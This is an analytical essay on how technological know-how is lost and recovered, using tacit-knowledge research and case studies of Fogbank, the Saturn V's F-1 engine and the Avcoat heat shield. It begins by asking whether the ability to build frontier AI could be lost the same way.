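# How technological know-how has been lost, and whether frontier AI could be lost the same way

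## What it means to lose know-how

Know-how is the practical ability to make something work. A physicist can understand the theory of why a laser emits light and still fail to build one. People can lose know-how even when the books on a subject survive. Weavers, swordsmiths and rocket engineers have all made products that their successors could not, in some cases only a few decades later.

A small number of companies train frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. These companies keep many of their methods to themselves, and a handful of factories make the chips. This concentration and secrecy might make the know-how easier to lose, even though much of frontier AI is software, which anyone with the files can copy. Whether people could lose the ability to build such models depends on what that ability consists of and on what "lost" means. Writers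 on technology use the word for some very different situations.

### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, quotes two definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge is what people can put into words or symbols, and so pass to a stranger in a document or computer file. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This definition covers both knowledge that people could write down but haven't and knowledge that may be impossible to write down.

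Carrigan's own example falls on the easy side of that line. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but many of their centrifuges went out of balance and destroyed themselves. Technicians had been assembling the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to unbalance a rotor turning 60,000 times a minute or more. One line in a manual ("wear fabric gloves") would have prevented the problem, but the engineers had to work it out by trial and error, losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks.

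The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi studied know-how that is hard to put into words. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". An earlier paper, *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), uses the example of riding a bicycle. The rider coordinates many small muscular acts without being able to say what they are, and would fall off if they attended to each one. A motion study can identify some of the acts, which may help in training, but the learner still has to find the knack of combining them. Recognition works the same way. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks but learn to diagnose at the bedside, with a teacher.

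Polanyi argued that people can teach skills they cannot fully put into words. In his view, teaching succeeds only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to fill the gap between the instruction and the act, and so discovers something the teacher could not say. If he is right, a set of instructions is complete only for readers who already have the background to fill its gaps, and later readers may lack that background.

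### The laser that nobody could build from a paper

The sociologist Harry Collins found a good test of this in the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser, a carbon dioxide gas laser that ran at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it early in 1970, when other laboratories had been trying and failing to make such a laser work at that pressure. The equipment cost only £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had built one could build another of the simpler type in a few days. Success was also easy to judge, because the device either produced a laser beam or didn't. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built or were building one, and later members of the five North American laboratories from which the technique had spread.

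Nobody Collins spoke to had made a TEA laser work from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. In four of the twelve transfers he traced, a person had gone to work at the other laboratory for a time. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details of the laser but had never built one, and both failed.

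Some of this was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done it but never enough to let anyone else do it. But the builders also did not know which details mattered. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalled that people working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long, so its inductance (its opposition to a rapid change of current) was too high and the laser would not fire. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor up close to the electrode. Builders could also think that precision mattered when it did not. One source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which one group found impossible.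 Yet the electrodes that another group filed roughly from templates worked, as did the lengths of aluminium banister rail that an American laboratory used.

Collins made a stronger claim in the interview than in print, saying that nobody succeeded without having spent time in a laboratory with a working laser. In the 1974 paper he counted telephone calls among the channels and allowed that a laboratory might reinvent the device without help. Two European laboratories had been no more than six months behind the Canadians on a more advanced version. Collins also thought his case unusually favourable to his thesis, because the field was so new that few of its skills had become part of a physicist's ordinary training. The study is therefore good evidence that documents alone are a poor way to pass on a young technique, but it does not establish that a technique is lost when the people who can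 carry it out are gone.

Know-how can be slow to pass on even through personal contact. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows physicists trying to measure how long a sapphire crystal rings after it is set vibrating, which they express as a "quality factor", or Q. For about twenty years a Moscow group had reported values of up to 400 million, while no laboratory elsewhere had exceeded roughly 50 million, and some Western physicists doubted the Russian figure. In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow. Afterwards the Glasgow team tried twenty ways of suspending a crystal and still fell short, using a sample that turned out to be worse than their visitor had told them. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a further week's work they passed 100 million. Collins attributes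 at least some of the delay to missing tacit knowledge, though poor crystals and Cold War isolation also contributed.

The same paper lists five kinds of knowledge that a visit can pass on. The first is a trick that experts may be hiding or that a journal may have had no room to print. The second is something the experts don't realise the visitor needs to be told, and the visitor doesn't know to ask about. The third is something people can convey only by pointing to it or letting the other person feel it. The fourth is a habit whose importance neither party has noticed, but which the visitor picks up anyway. The fifth is an ability that people exercise without knowing how, such as forming a proper sentence in their own language.

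Much of this can become routine as a field matures. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first a laboratory needed one technician with "golden hands" to get the reaction to work, and now it buys a machine. The machine replaces the technician's skill, which makes the method easier for a laboratory to maintain but leaves all laboratories dependent on whoever can make the machine.

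### Four outcomes that people call "lost"

Maas's *Technically Lost* grades missing technologies on a long scale, from those that are simply no longer made to those that nobody knows how to reproduce. Four outcomes are enough to describe whether and how an ability comes back.

Many "lost" technologies have only been abandoned and are easy to restart. One of Maas's examples is the automatic hat tipper, a gadget that raised a gentleman's bowler for him. People stopped wanting it, so nobody paid to keep making it. We still know how it works, and a competent workshop could make one again.

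Restarting can also be possible but expensive, when part of the knowledge is gone but some people, records or equipment survive. McDonald's changed the formula of its "special sauce" in 1991 and then lost track of the original. In 2004 it had to reconstruct the recipe, working closely with one of its suppliers. This presumably cost much less than reconstructing a rocket engine, but a filed recipe would have avoided the expense.

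Reinvention means regaining an ability by fresh trial and error because the surviving people and records are no longer enough. Britain's Royal Navy had adopted lemon juice against scurvy by 1799. In the mid-1800s it lost this knowledge, especially after it switched in 1860 to a substitute that did not work, and the cure had to be rediscovered in the early 1900s. Sailors had known that the juice worked but had not known about vitamin C, so they could not tell a good substitute from a useless one. American weapons makers faced a similar problem more recently with Fogbank, a classified warhead material. MacKenzie and Spinardi coined the word "uninvention" for the loss of so much tacit knowledge that a technology would have to be invented again.

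The line between a costly restart and reinvention is blurred. Polaroid's instant film was a recent and familiar product, but its exact chemistry was in practice lost when the company stopped production in 2008, and a group called the Impossible Project had to re-engineer it.

Finally, some abilities have not returned so far. The usual example is that of Girolamo Segato, an Italian Egyptologist of the early nineteenth century, who found a way to mineralise corpses and body parts so that they kept their shape, texture and elasticity. He destroyed his notes and died soon afterwards. The University of Florence still has specimens, but nobody knows how he made them. Fortier-Dubois, in *we rarely lose technology*, doubts that such a case counts as lost technology, since only Segato ever knew the technique. That is a fair objection to using Segato to measure how often technologies vanish, but his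 case is still an excellent illustration of how one can vanish.

### Lost to whom, and lost for what purpose

A single organisation can lose know-how, as with the sauce, and so can a whole society. The Middle East had a sophisticated printing trade between the ninth and fourteenth centuries, but according to Maas the region forgot it so completely that its existence came to light again only recently. Printing continued in East Asia.

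Loss across the whole world is much harder to find. In 2011 the writer Kevin Kelly claimed that no species of technology had ever gone globally extinct, and Maas recounts how people trying to refute him kept proposing candidates, such as the 8-track tape player, that turned out to survive somewhere. Fortier-Dubois went through almost every commonly cited case and also concluded that real loss is rare, because people tend to document important techniques and can take surviving objects apart. But both arguments set a low bar for survival. A craft that one enthusiast practises on another continent is not extinct, but a government or company that needs the product next year may be no better off than if it were. A lone enthusiast may also be unable to preserve some kinds of knowledge. In a 2010 book that Taber reviewed, Collins argued that a significant part of tacit knowledge belongs to a society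 rather than to any one member. If so, a community could lose that knowledge by scattering, even if every member were still alive.

It also matters whether people have lost only a particular product or also the ability to reach the same end by other means. Antonio Stradivari's violins are a familiar test case. *Listener evaluations of new and Old Italian violins* (Fritz, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with 55 listeners in Paris and 82 in New York. In each, soloists wearing darkened goggles played three new violins and three Stradivaris behind a screen. Listeners judged that the new violins carried better in the hall, generally preferred them, and could not reliably tell new from old. *Soloist evaluations of six Old Italian and six new violins* describes an earlier blind test in which six of ten soloists chose a new violin for an imaginary concert tour.

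*Materials Engineering of Violin Soundboards by Stradivari and Guarneri* disagrees, arguing that violin making really has declined. It notes that Stradivari has been favoured in blind tests with recordings, where listeners can switch freely between violins. It criticises live tests because listeners' memories fade and the violins are not matched for loudness. The objection about memory has some force, even though the Paris listeners heard each pair of violins in alternation. The objection about loudness is weaker, at least when the question is which violin carries better, because matching the volume would remove much of what the listeners were judging. Either way, concert soloists today can get a violin that fills a hall, so if any know-how has been lost, it is how to make one particular kind of violin.

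### What frontier AI is made of

The model behind a chatbot is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into small pieces, and computes how likely each possible next piece is. The numbers inside the function start out random, so its output is at first gibberish. During training, a program compares the function's predictions with real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of pieces. Further training rewards helpful answers and correctly finished tasks. All this depends on six layers.

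The ideas are the designs and principles that specify what form the function should take, how to adjust its numbers, and how much data a model of a given size needs. Researchers have published many of them, including the transformer, the 2017 design that most leading language models are based on, but companies have kept many later ones private.

Engineers turn the ideas into code that prepares the data, splits one training run across thousands of chips, recovers when some of those chips fail, and delivers the finished model to its users.

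A model learns from data, much of which is text, computer code and images from the internet. Companies add examples they pay experts to write, as well as practice problems whose answers a computer can check. They also put a lot of work into deciding what to throw away.

The weights are the numbers inside the function after training. They fit on ordinary storage drives, and a copy is as good as the original. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without training it again. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. But weights are a finished product, more like a working laser than directions for building one, and they don't include instructions for training a better model.

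Training a leading model takes weeks or months of arithmetic on many thousands of specialised chips, and serving it to the public takes more chips. Chips break and age, and replacing them requires a factory, the machines inside it and the suppliers those machines depend on.

Frontier AI also depends on skilled people, who decide which experiments are worth the money, notice when a training run is going wrong, and can make a good guess at the cause. Some of what they know is in their employers' internal documents. Collins's research on lasers bears most directly on how much of their knowledge those documents leave out, and how long a newcomer would need to work that out.

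One of these layers could fail without the others. The world could keep every file of model weights but lose the chip factories, or keep the factories while the teams that train the models broke up. Judging whether frontier AI could be lost therefore means identifying the conditions that led to real losses of know-how in the past and checking each layer for them separately.

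## Fogbank and the impurity nobody recorded

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The US government made it for years, stopped, and later found that it could no longer make it properly. Regaining the ability took years, even though the government had a large budget, national weapons laboratories and examples of the finished product in its old warheads. The case is especially useful because engineers eventually traced the trouble to one physical cause.

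### Starting again in 2000

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*. It went into the W76, a warhead that American submarines carry on their Trident missiles. Production stopped when the orders ended, and in the early 1990s the government decided to dismantle the plant. Only a pilot plant that had made small batches for testing survived.

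A change in policy revived demand for Fogbank. The United States stopped underground nuclear tests in 1992. Because it could no longer test new designs, it planned from then on to refurbish its existing warheads indefinitely. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the warheads, settled on a plan to keep the W76 in service until at least 2040, which required more Fogbank.

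The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had rated Fogbank among the programme's highest risks from the start. The material had always been difficult to make, its makers had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how to produce it had retired or left. Secrecy probably made things worse, because the process was classified and no university or outside company could have preserved the skill in the meantime.

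NNSA planned to build a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, use the pilot plant for practice during construction, and develop another material that was easier to make. The plan was sensible, but NNSA did not carry out any part of it properly.

### A plant that opened a year late

NNSA wanted the new plant running by March 2005 and scheduled construction backwards from that date, with no margin for delay. Y-12 had not built a new manufacturing facility for 30 years, so the site was out of practice at building plants as well as at making Fogbank. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff on the equipment and calibrate the instruments. It also disagreed with NNSA about the safety rules, and late in the project NNSA told it to meet stricter ones, which meant installing earthquake-resistant equipment. The manager of the W76 programme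 warned headquarters but had no authority over the construction. The plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for relearning how to make Fogbank.

More work at the pilot plant might have made up for some of this. NNSA ran the plant from 2000 to 2003, then moved the money to other warheads. In 2004, expecting delays at the new plant, the agency paid for more pilot work, and staff found that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. But they did less of this work than NNSA had planned, and GAO concluded that the agency had missed chances to learn about the process before the new plant opened.

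In March 2007, six months before the first refurbished warhead was due, NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for the design laboratories and production plants. The effort failed to rescue the deadline, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. (The Washington Examiner dates Code Blue to September 2007, but GAO describes it as an attempt to meet the September date, so it must have begun earlier.)

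NNSA was making usable Fogbank by spring 2008. That August, Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) relayed news that Y-12 had completed its first set of refurbished parts, although officials would not confirm that Fogbank had caused the delay. The Navy had hoped to start putting refurbished warheads on its submarines in April 2008, but had to wait a year and replace ageing parts in the old warheads in the meantime.

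### What the cleaning removed

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the W76, explained the failure in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in its journal. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes it. Most of the original staff were gone, so engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records. They then had to run it in a new building that met modern health and safety requirements.

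The modern cleaning step was more thorough than the original and removed a substance that the old one had left behind. In the original process, this substance had produced an impurity that slightly altered the Fogbank's structure. A later stage of manufacture depended on that altered structure, so the new, purer Fogbank did not work.

The original makers did not know that they depended on the impurity. They never tested for it or controlled it, because their cleaning process usually happened to leave enough. They noted some production failures like those their successors had, so perhaps the level occasionally dropped too low for them too, but they did not find the cause.

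MSDN Magazine (2016), a publication for programmers, used Fogbank to argue that even a major investment in documentation cannot catch everything. Nobody in 1985 knew that each batch needed a certain amount of the residue, so even a conscientious record keeper would not have written it down. That person could have described the cleaning step in detail, and might have listed the residue as contamination and set an upper limit for it.

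If the engineers had had an exact description of the old cleaning step and followed it, they would presumably have reproduced the impurity without understanding it. But they could not copy the old plant exactly, because it would not have met the new safety rules. Anyone who changes a process needs to know which changes are harmless, and a list of steps does not contain that information. Retired staff might have recognised the failure, or insisted on the old cleaning method out of habit, but they could not have explained why it mattered. Collins's list of what a laboratory visit can pass on includes similar habits, whose importance neither the expert nor the visitor has noticed.

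This way of losing know-how can be called the unrecognised necessary step. A producer unknowingly relies on something, and nothing goes wrong until somebody changes it, often for a good reason. The Royal Navy did much the same when it replaced lemon juice, and an unnoticed impurity may also help explain the loss of Damascus steel.

A working factory can also make this mistake, but it is much more likely to catch it. If it changes its cleaning fluid on Monday and gets bad batches on Tuesday, somebody will suspect the fluid. At Y-12, the building, the equipment, the cleaning method and most of the staff had changed since the last good batch. The engineers had many possible causes to investigate and few people who remembered what normal production looked like.

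Once the engineers had found the cause, they worked out how much of the impurity Fogbank needs. They now add it in a separate step and monitor the amount, so they can correct a shortage that the original makers could not have identified. A future team can also learn from a manual about a requirement that the old process met by accident. In 2009, NNSA described the new Fogbank as "as good as, if not better than" the original. The claim is plausible given what the engineers had learned, though the agency was under criticism and had every reason to make it.

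### Where the $69 million went

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of this solving the production problems and $23 million developing a substitute. The remaining $24 million kept the Pantex plant in Texas, which assembles the warheads, on standby during the 2008 fiscal year while staff at Y-12 relearned how to make Fogbank. Part of that money was spent maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble yet.

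People sometimes quote a total of $92 million, which they get by adding the $23 million for the substitute to GAO's $69 million, which already includes it. The mistake may have started with the Washington Examiner, which mentions the money for the substitute and then "an additional $69 million". The $23 million figure has caused other confusion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009) notes that the Washington Post gave it as the price of the new plant.

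Even the correct total is less than the full cost of getting Fogbank back, because it covers only the overrun and excludes the cost of building the new plant.

### Lost knowledge or bad management?

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009) argued that poor planning and incompetence among NNSA's managers contributed at least as much to the problem as a shortage of trained workers or modern buildings.

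GAO's findings strongly support this argument. The delay in opening the plant matched the delay to the whole programme almost exactly. NNSA's own review of its earlier refurbishment of the W87 warhead had also warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. Yet in 2000 NNSA decided not to pursue a substitute for Fogbank, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could make it again.

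NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to produce the material. In questions and answers reproduced in *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), which the same Center posted six days later, the agency attributed the trouble to the normal challenges of starting up a complex production line, which retirements had made harder. This is hard to reconcile with GAO's finding that the agency had lost knowledge of how to make Fogbank, or with the title that Los Alamos chose for its article. NNSA does have a point about the impurity, though. The government had lost the ability to make Fogbank, but it could not have forgotten that the impurity mattered, because nobody had ever known that.

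Bad management explains most of the missed deadline. NNSA had estimated that it would need two years to relearn the process, which was roughly right, since the new plant opened in about spring 2006 and was producing usable Fogbank by spring 2008. If the plant had opened on time, the first warhead would probably have been close to schedule, and few people outside the weapons programme would have heard of Fogbank. But bad management does not explain why an organisation that had made the material for over a decade needed two years of practice to make it again.

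Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* goes further than the Center did. People had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for building a newly designed warhead, the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Nuclear Watch replied that NNSA had only needed to give some emphasis to restarting production. That is too dismissive, since Code Blue gave Fogbank as much emphasis as the agency could and still missed the deadline by a year. But the recovery does weaken the case for a new warhead, at least where that case rested on Fogbank. Oak Ridge Today (2019) reported that Y-12 had finished its work on the refurbished W76 after a decade.

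### The substitute

NNSA had two other reasons for dropping the substitute in 2000. Los Alamos's computer models were not good enough to show that another material would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because it had worked in real nuclear tests. By March 2007 the models had improved and the agency was desperate enough to try again. Los Alamos expected to certify the new material by the end of 2009. By then Y-12 was making good Fogbank. NNSA and the Navy wanted all the W76 warheads to be alike, so NNSA kept the substitute only as a hedge.

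Developing the substitute cost $23 million, almost the same as the $22 million spent on repairing the original process. A user who has lost a product may therefore be able to replace it for about the price of recovering it. The difficulty is knowing whether the replacement works. Collins's laser builders could find out the same day whether a makeshift electrode would do, but nobody could set off a warhead to check a new material, so the substitute had to wait until computer models were good enough to replace the test.

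A substitute can also fail, as happened with the B61 bomb, another weapon in the same refurbishment programme. The B61 contained a plastic that NNSA no longer made. The agency had planned to reuse the old plastic, but tests showed that it did not work properly under certain conditions. NNSA spent $11 million trying to develop a better material but could not produce one that held its shape and met every requirement. US Strategic Command, which sets the military requirements, then concluded that the 1960s requirement behind those tests was out of date. The old plastic was therefore good enough, and NNSA salvaged it from other B61s that it was taking apart. Nobody had to relearn how to make the plastic, but salvage can work only as long as there are old bombs to dismantle.

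The engineers' discoveries about Fogbank do not explain how to restart production of other materials. In March 2020, Allison Bawden, a director at GAO, warned Congress that future warheads would need newly made explosives, including some that NNSA had not produced at scale since 1993. According to The War Zone, she gave Fogbank as her example of what could go wrong.

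## The Saturn V and the loss of tools, suppliers and trades

One plant made Fogbank, and engineers eventually traced its failure to one impurity. The Saturn V, the rocket that sent Apollo astronauts to the Moon, is a more complicated case. Many companies made parts for the 110-metre rocket. Thirteen flew between 1967 and 1973, and nobody has built one since. A popular explanation is that NASA, the American space agency, lost or destroyed the blueprints.

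### What happened to the blueprints

The space historian Dwayne Day looked for them, as he describes in The Space Review's *Thunder in a bottle*. The National Archives near Atlanta hold hundreds of thousands of pages of technical documents on microfilm and in boxes, but with considerable gaps. Day also visited archives in Florida, Alabama and Texas. He found nothing close to a complete set anywhere and concluded that none had ever existed.

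In 2013, when NASA was testing parts from old Saturn V engines, a rival claim appeared that all Apollo documentation was still on file. Day's account is more believable because he had been through the archives and could explain the gaps. The 2013 claim may be roughly true of the main engine, whose maker kept unusually good records, but it is wrong about the rocket as a whole.

Much of the missing paperwork had never belonged to NASA. Contractors produced it and kept it at their own sites, and the companies that built the first and second stages did not share theirs with each other. When the contracts ended, the companies could throw the documents away unless a contract said otherwise. Governments still buy complicated machines on these terms. The US Air Force gets manuals for maintaining and repairing its fighter planes, but the manufacturer keeps the detailed instructions for building them.

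The contractors had also scrapped their tools by the mid-1970s. Building a Saturn V took special equipment, such as frames that could hold a fuel tank ten metres across, and a company with no more tanks to build can use the floor space for other work. Someone with perfect drawings of the rocket would therefore have to design and build the tools first, which would require another large set of drawings.

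The workers held the remaining knowledge. Day compares the rocket to a house, whose plans don't explain how to hammer in a nail. Polanyi made the same point about instructions in general.

Day doubts that NASA would want the old blueprints. A modern manufacturer would use computer-controlled machines, lighter alloys and welding methods that did not exist in the 1960s, and could make many parts lighter and stronger. He is probably right, which makes the loss of the documents much less serious. But the same progress makes any surviving drawings harder to use, because engineers drew them for manufacturers with 1960s materials and welders.

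### An engine built by hand

The F-1 engine shows how much the drawings left out. Five of these engines powered the Saturn V's first stage. Each burned kerosene with liquid oxygen and produced about 6.7 million newtons of thrust. A smaller burner, called the gas generator, drove a turbine that powered a pump. The pump forced almost three tons of propellant a second through the injector, a metal plate full of holes, into the combustion chamber.

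Rocketdyne, the company that made the F-1, relied heavily on manual skill. Each engine had thousands of welds, and a single weld could take a day. Workers also drilled the injector's holes by hand. When NASA engineers examined an old injector decades later, they could see where someone had started a hole in the wrong place, stopped, and moved the drill. Rocketdyne had kept the part, presumably because its staff knew the flaw was harmless, but nobody could learn that from a drawing of a perfect injector. Every engine had small quirks like this, and many went unrecorded. Erin Betts, one of the NASA engineers, said the team wanted to find out which imperfections an engine could tolerate.

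The original designers did not fully understand the engine either. Early F-1s tended to explode on the test stand because the burning propellant rotated faster and faster, reaching thousands of turns a second, and shook the engine to pieces. Rocketdyne's engineers fixed this by attaching short metal barriers, called baffles, to the face of the injector. They used trial and error to find an arrangement that worked, but never established whether it was the best one. Baffles take up room that could hold more fuel holes, so a better arrangement might have given more thrust.

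The drawings show where each baffle goes, but not which baffles are essential or how far one could be moved before the engine became dangerous. A manufacturer who changed the injector would therefore have to test the engine again. Rocketdyne did know that the baffles were necessary, whereas Fogbank's makers did not know that their material needed the impurity.

### The tapes and the restart estimate

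NASA expected the engines to be useful again, so it tried to preserve the ability to make them. Under the F-1 Production Knowledge Retention Program, Rocketdyne compiled twenty volumes on subjects such as the injector, the valves and engine assembly. Its staff also recorded interviews with the people who had designed and built the F-1, asking which parts were hard to make and what tricks they had learned. Several complete engines went into storage, where later engineers could examine them.

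Interviewing the workers was an excellent idea, and much more than Fogbank's makers did. Interviews can record a trick that never reached the drawings if somebody thinks to mention it, but they are less likely to capture habits that neither the worker nor the interviewer has noticed. Nobody knows how much the programme missed, because nobody has tried to build a new F-1 from its records.

Rocketdyne worked out what restarting F-1 production would involve. In 1992 NASA was studying rockets for a return to the Moon, and one candidate engine was the F-1A, a more powerful version of the F-1 that Rocketdyne had already demonstrated on two engines. The company counted 248 employees and 76 available retirees with F-1 experience. According to The Space Review, Rocketdyne estimated that reactivating the production line would cost $315 million, about 18% of the $1.77 billion spent on the original eight-year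 development (both in 1991 dollars).

The ratio is plausible, because a restart would not have had to go through the engine explosions again. But the forecast came from the company that would have received the money, and it apparently left out the cost of reactivating the special test stands. NNSA had been similarly confident about Fogbank, though Rocketdyne had better grounds, since it had recently restarted production of its Delta engines after about twenty years.

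The more engines NASA ordered, the less the $315 million reactivation would have added to the price of each. Rocketdyne expected to charge $15 million per engine if NASA ordered at least 40. The reactivation would have added about $8 million per engine to an order of 40, and more than $31 million per engine to an order of ten. NASA never placed an order. When it was choosing engines for another Moon rocket in about 2006, it considered the RS-68, which was already in production for a different customer.

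So in 1992 Rocketdyne still knew how to make the F-1. It had experienced staff, good records, complete engines and a price, but no buyer. Its ability to make the engine weakened every year as the staff grew older, and Day warned in 2006 that far fewer of them were left.

### Firing a museum piece

By 2012 NASA was designing the Space Launch System (SLS), its new Moon rocket, and considering large kerosene engines for the boosters. Nobody at its Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama had real experience with engines of that size. Young engineers there got permission to take apart an F-1 stored since NASA cancelled the Moon mission it was meant for.

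They soon found they did not have the tools to open the engine. They covered it with small stickers, projected patterns of stripes onto it, photographed it, and used the images to build a computer model of the outside, from which they could design new tools. One bolt needed its own adapter, which they printed from metal powder in less than half a day. They scanned the parts as they removed them. The scans were so precise that they picked up soot on the turbine blades from a firing in the 1960s.

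Next they removed the gas generator from a second engine, which had been on display at the Smithsonian's air and space museum. The metal was in good condition, but all the seals and gaskets had hardened or rotted. Replacing them took a lot of work because the plastics industry had changed since the 1960s, and the engineers had to find modern materials that were suitable. They also made some new metal parts by using a laser to melt powder into shape (Pearlman, 2013, *Blast from the Past*). The gas generator ran for 20 seconds on 10 January 2013. NASA carried out eleven firings in all, with advice from people who had worked on the original engine, and took measurements that nobody had taken in the 1960s.

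The tests showed that engineers can learn a great deal from old hardware, and that modern scanning and printing can replace some lost tools very quickly. But they did not show that anyone could make an F-1, because the engineers had only restored an original gas generator, a small and fairly simple part of the engine. They could not fire a whole F-1 because NASA had converted the old test stand to other uses, and the surrounding city of Huntsville had grown so much that the noise might have broken windows all over town. So they did not fire the main combustion chamber, where the violent rotation that destroyed the early engines had happened.

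Rocketdyne and a partner, Dynetics, hoped to sell NASA the F-1B, a new engine based on the F-1's design and test results. They planned to reduce the combustion chamber and nozzle from 5,600 manufactured parts to 40, which would have eliminated most of the welding. The F-1B could therefore have been built without recovering the original welders' skill. But NASA kept solid-fuel boosters for the SLS, so it did not need either engine.

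Production of the Saturn V probably couldn't simply be restarted, because building an exact copy would mean recreating tools, suppliers and trades that disappeared about fifty years ago. But NASA can again send people to the Moon and back, which is what the rocket was for. In April 2026 its SLS rocket launched four astronauts on a trip around the Moon. *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, put spending on SLS, its capsule and their ground systems at more than $55 billion by September 2025. NASA would have had to spend most of that even with a full set of Saturn V blueprints, because it wanted a different rocket and a larger capsule.

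### Relearning the Apollo heat shield

NASA did restart production of one Apollo product, Avcoat, which protected the capsules when they returned to the atmosphere at about 11 kilometres a second. Avcoat consists mainly of resin, silica fibres and tiny hollow spheres. The heat chars its surface, and the resin underneath breaks down into gas. This gas has to filter out through the char, and it forms a cooler layer that pushes the hot plasma away from the capsule (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *How NASA engineered around a known Avcoat failure mode*).

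To apply Avcoat, technicians glued a fibreglass honeycomb to the capsule and filled its several hundred thousand cells one at a time. At first they packed the material in by hand, but this left gaps, so the manufacturer developed a gun that filled each cell from the bottom up.

In the mid-2000s NASA began planning Orion, a capsule shaped like Apollo's but about 30% wider. By then nobody had made Avcoat for decades. Venkatapathy, who worked on the project at NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the recovery in *Ablators*. Suppliers had stopped making some of the ingredients, and others no longer met the specification. The honeycomb was different too. Textron, the company that now owned the process, had to recreate the tools, and train and certify people for every step. It also had to test the result extensively, because Apollo's safety record did not automatically apply to a reconstituted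 material. Koenig, Stewart and Harris add in *Orion Heat Shield Manufacturing Producibility Improvements for the EM-1 Flight Test Program* that the manufacturer had to redevelop the guns.

NASA chose the revived Avcoat after spending more than three years comparing eight materials. *Orion launch is trial by fire for Apollo-era heat shield* (Sheridan, 2014) reported that the first full shield took eight months to make. The restart was expensive, but NASA was willing to pay, and Textron still had a formula and a process to work from even though it had lost staff, tools and suppliers.

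Cracks appeared along the shield's seams after curing, and samples of the material were weaker than the design allowed for. Koenig and colleagues write that engineers could not find a definite cause for either problem before the flight. The cracks may not reflect lost knowledge, since Venkatapathy likens them to Apollo's experience, and the original makers may not have known how to prevent them either. The low strength is a more likely sign of missing skill, but it could also have come from the new ingredients or the new honeycomb, and the evidence does not show which. The engineers repaired the cracks, and the shield performed as expected on a test flight in December 2014, at about 80% of the speed of a return from the Moon and half the heating.

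### Why the shield cracked on Artemis I

NASA and Lockheed Martin, Orion's main contractor, relearned the Apollo method and then abandoned it. They kept Avcoat but cast it in blocks, which workers could machine and inspect before gluing them to the capsule. This got rid of the honeycomb and the cracks in its seams, and made the material stronger. The space columnist Leonard David quotes Lockheed Martin as saying that the job now took a quarter of the time and cost less. But while the honeycomb method had produced a shield in one piece, the new shield was made of fewer than 200 blocks, and engineers had to learn to seal the gaps between them.

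The new shield flew on Artemis I, an uncrewed mission around the Moon, in late 2022. It kept the capsule cool, but afterwards engineers found more than 100 places where charred material had broken off unexpectedly. NASA OIG listed this among several problems that posed significant risks to a future crew.

NASA traced the damage to trapped gas. Orion had made a "skip entry", dipping into the atmosphere, rising out of it and then re-entering. Between the dips the outside heating eased, so porous char formed more slowly, but the Avcoat was still hot enough to produce gas. Gas could not pass through most of the material, so pressure built up until it cracked. Some patches were permeable, and these did not crack. NASA had tested for a skip entry before the flight, but at much higher heating rates. The extra heat had turned the samples' surface into porous char, which let the gas escape and hid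 the problem.

Very little of this looks like forgetting. NASA deliberately changed the shield's construction and chose the skip entry, and then its ground tests failed to reproduce the flight. A rocket programme can make mistakes like these with all its veterans still at work. However, NASA's finding rests on a comparison between different patches of the new shield, so it does not establish whether Apollo's Avcoat, which was packed into honeycomb, was more permeable. If it was, the redesign may have repeated the mistake made with Fogbank.

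By the time NASA understood the problem, it had already built the shield for Artemis II, the first flight with a crew. Replacing it would have taken two years. NASA decided to keep the shield and bring the capsule in more steeply, so the capsule would spend less time in the conditions that had trapped the gas. Charlie Camarda, a former astronaut and an expert on heat shields, thought the mission should never have launched.

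The astronauts landed safely on 10 April 2026, and NASA (2026) soon reported much less damage to the heat shield than before. The detailed inspection found nine damaged places, compared with 103 on Artemis I (Lausson, 2026, *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*). One safe landing does not show how large the risk was, so it does not refute Camarda, but the steep fall in damage is good evidence that NASA had found the right cause.

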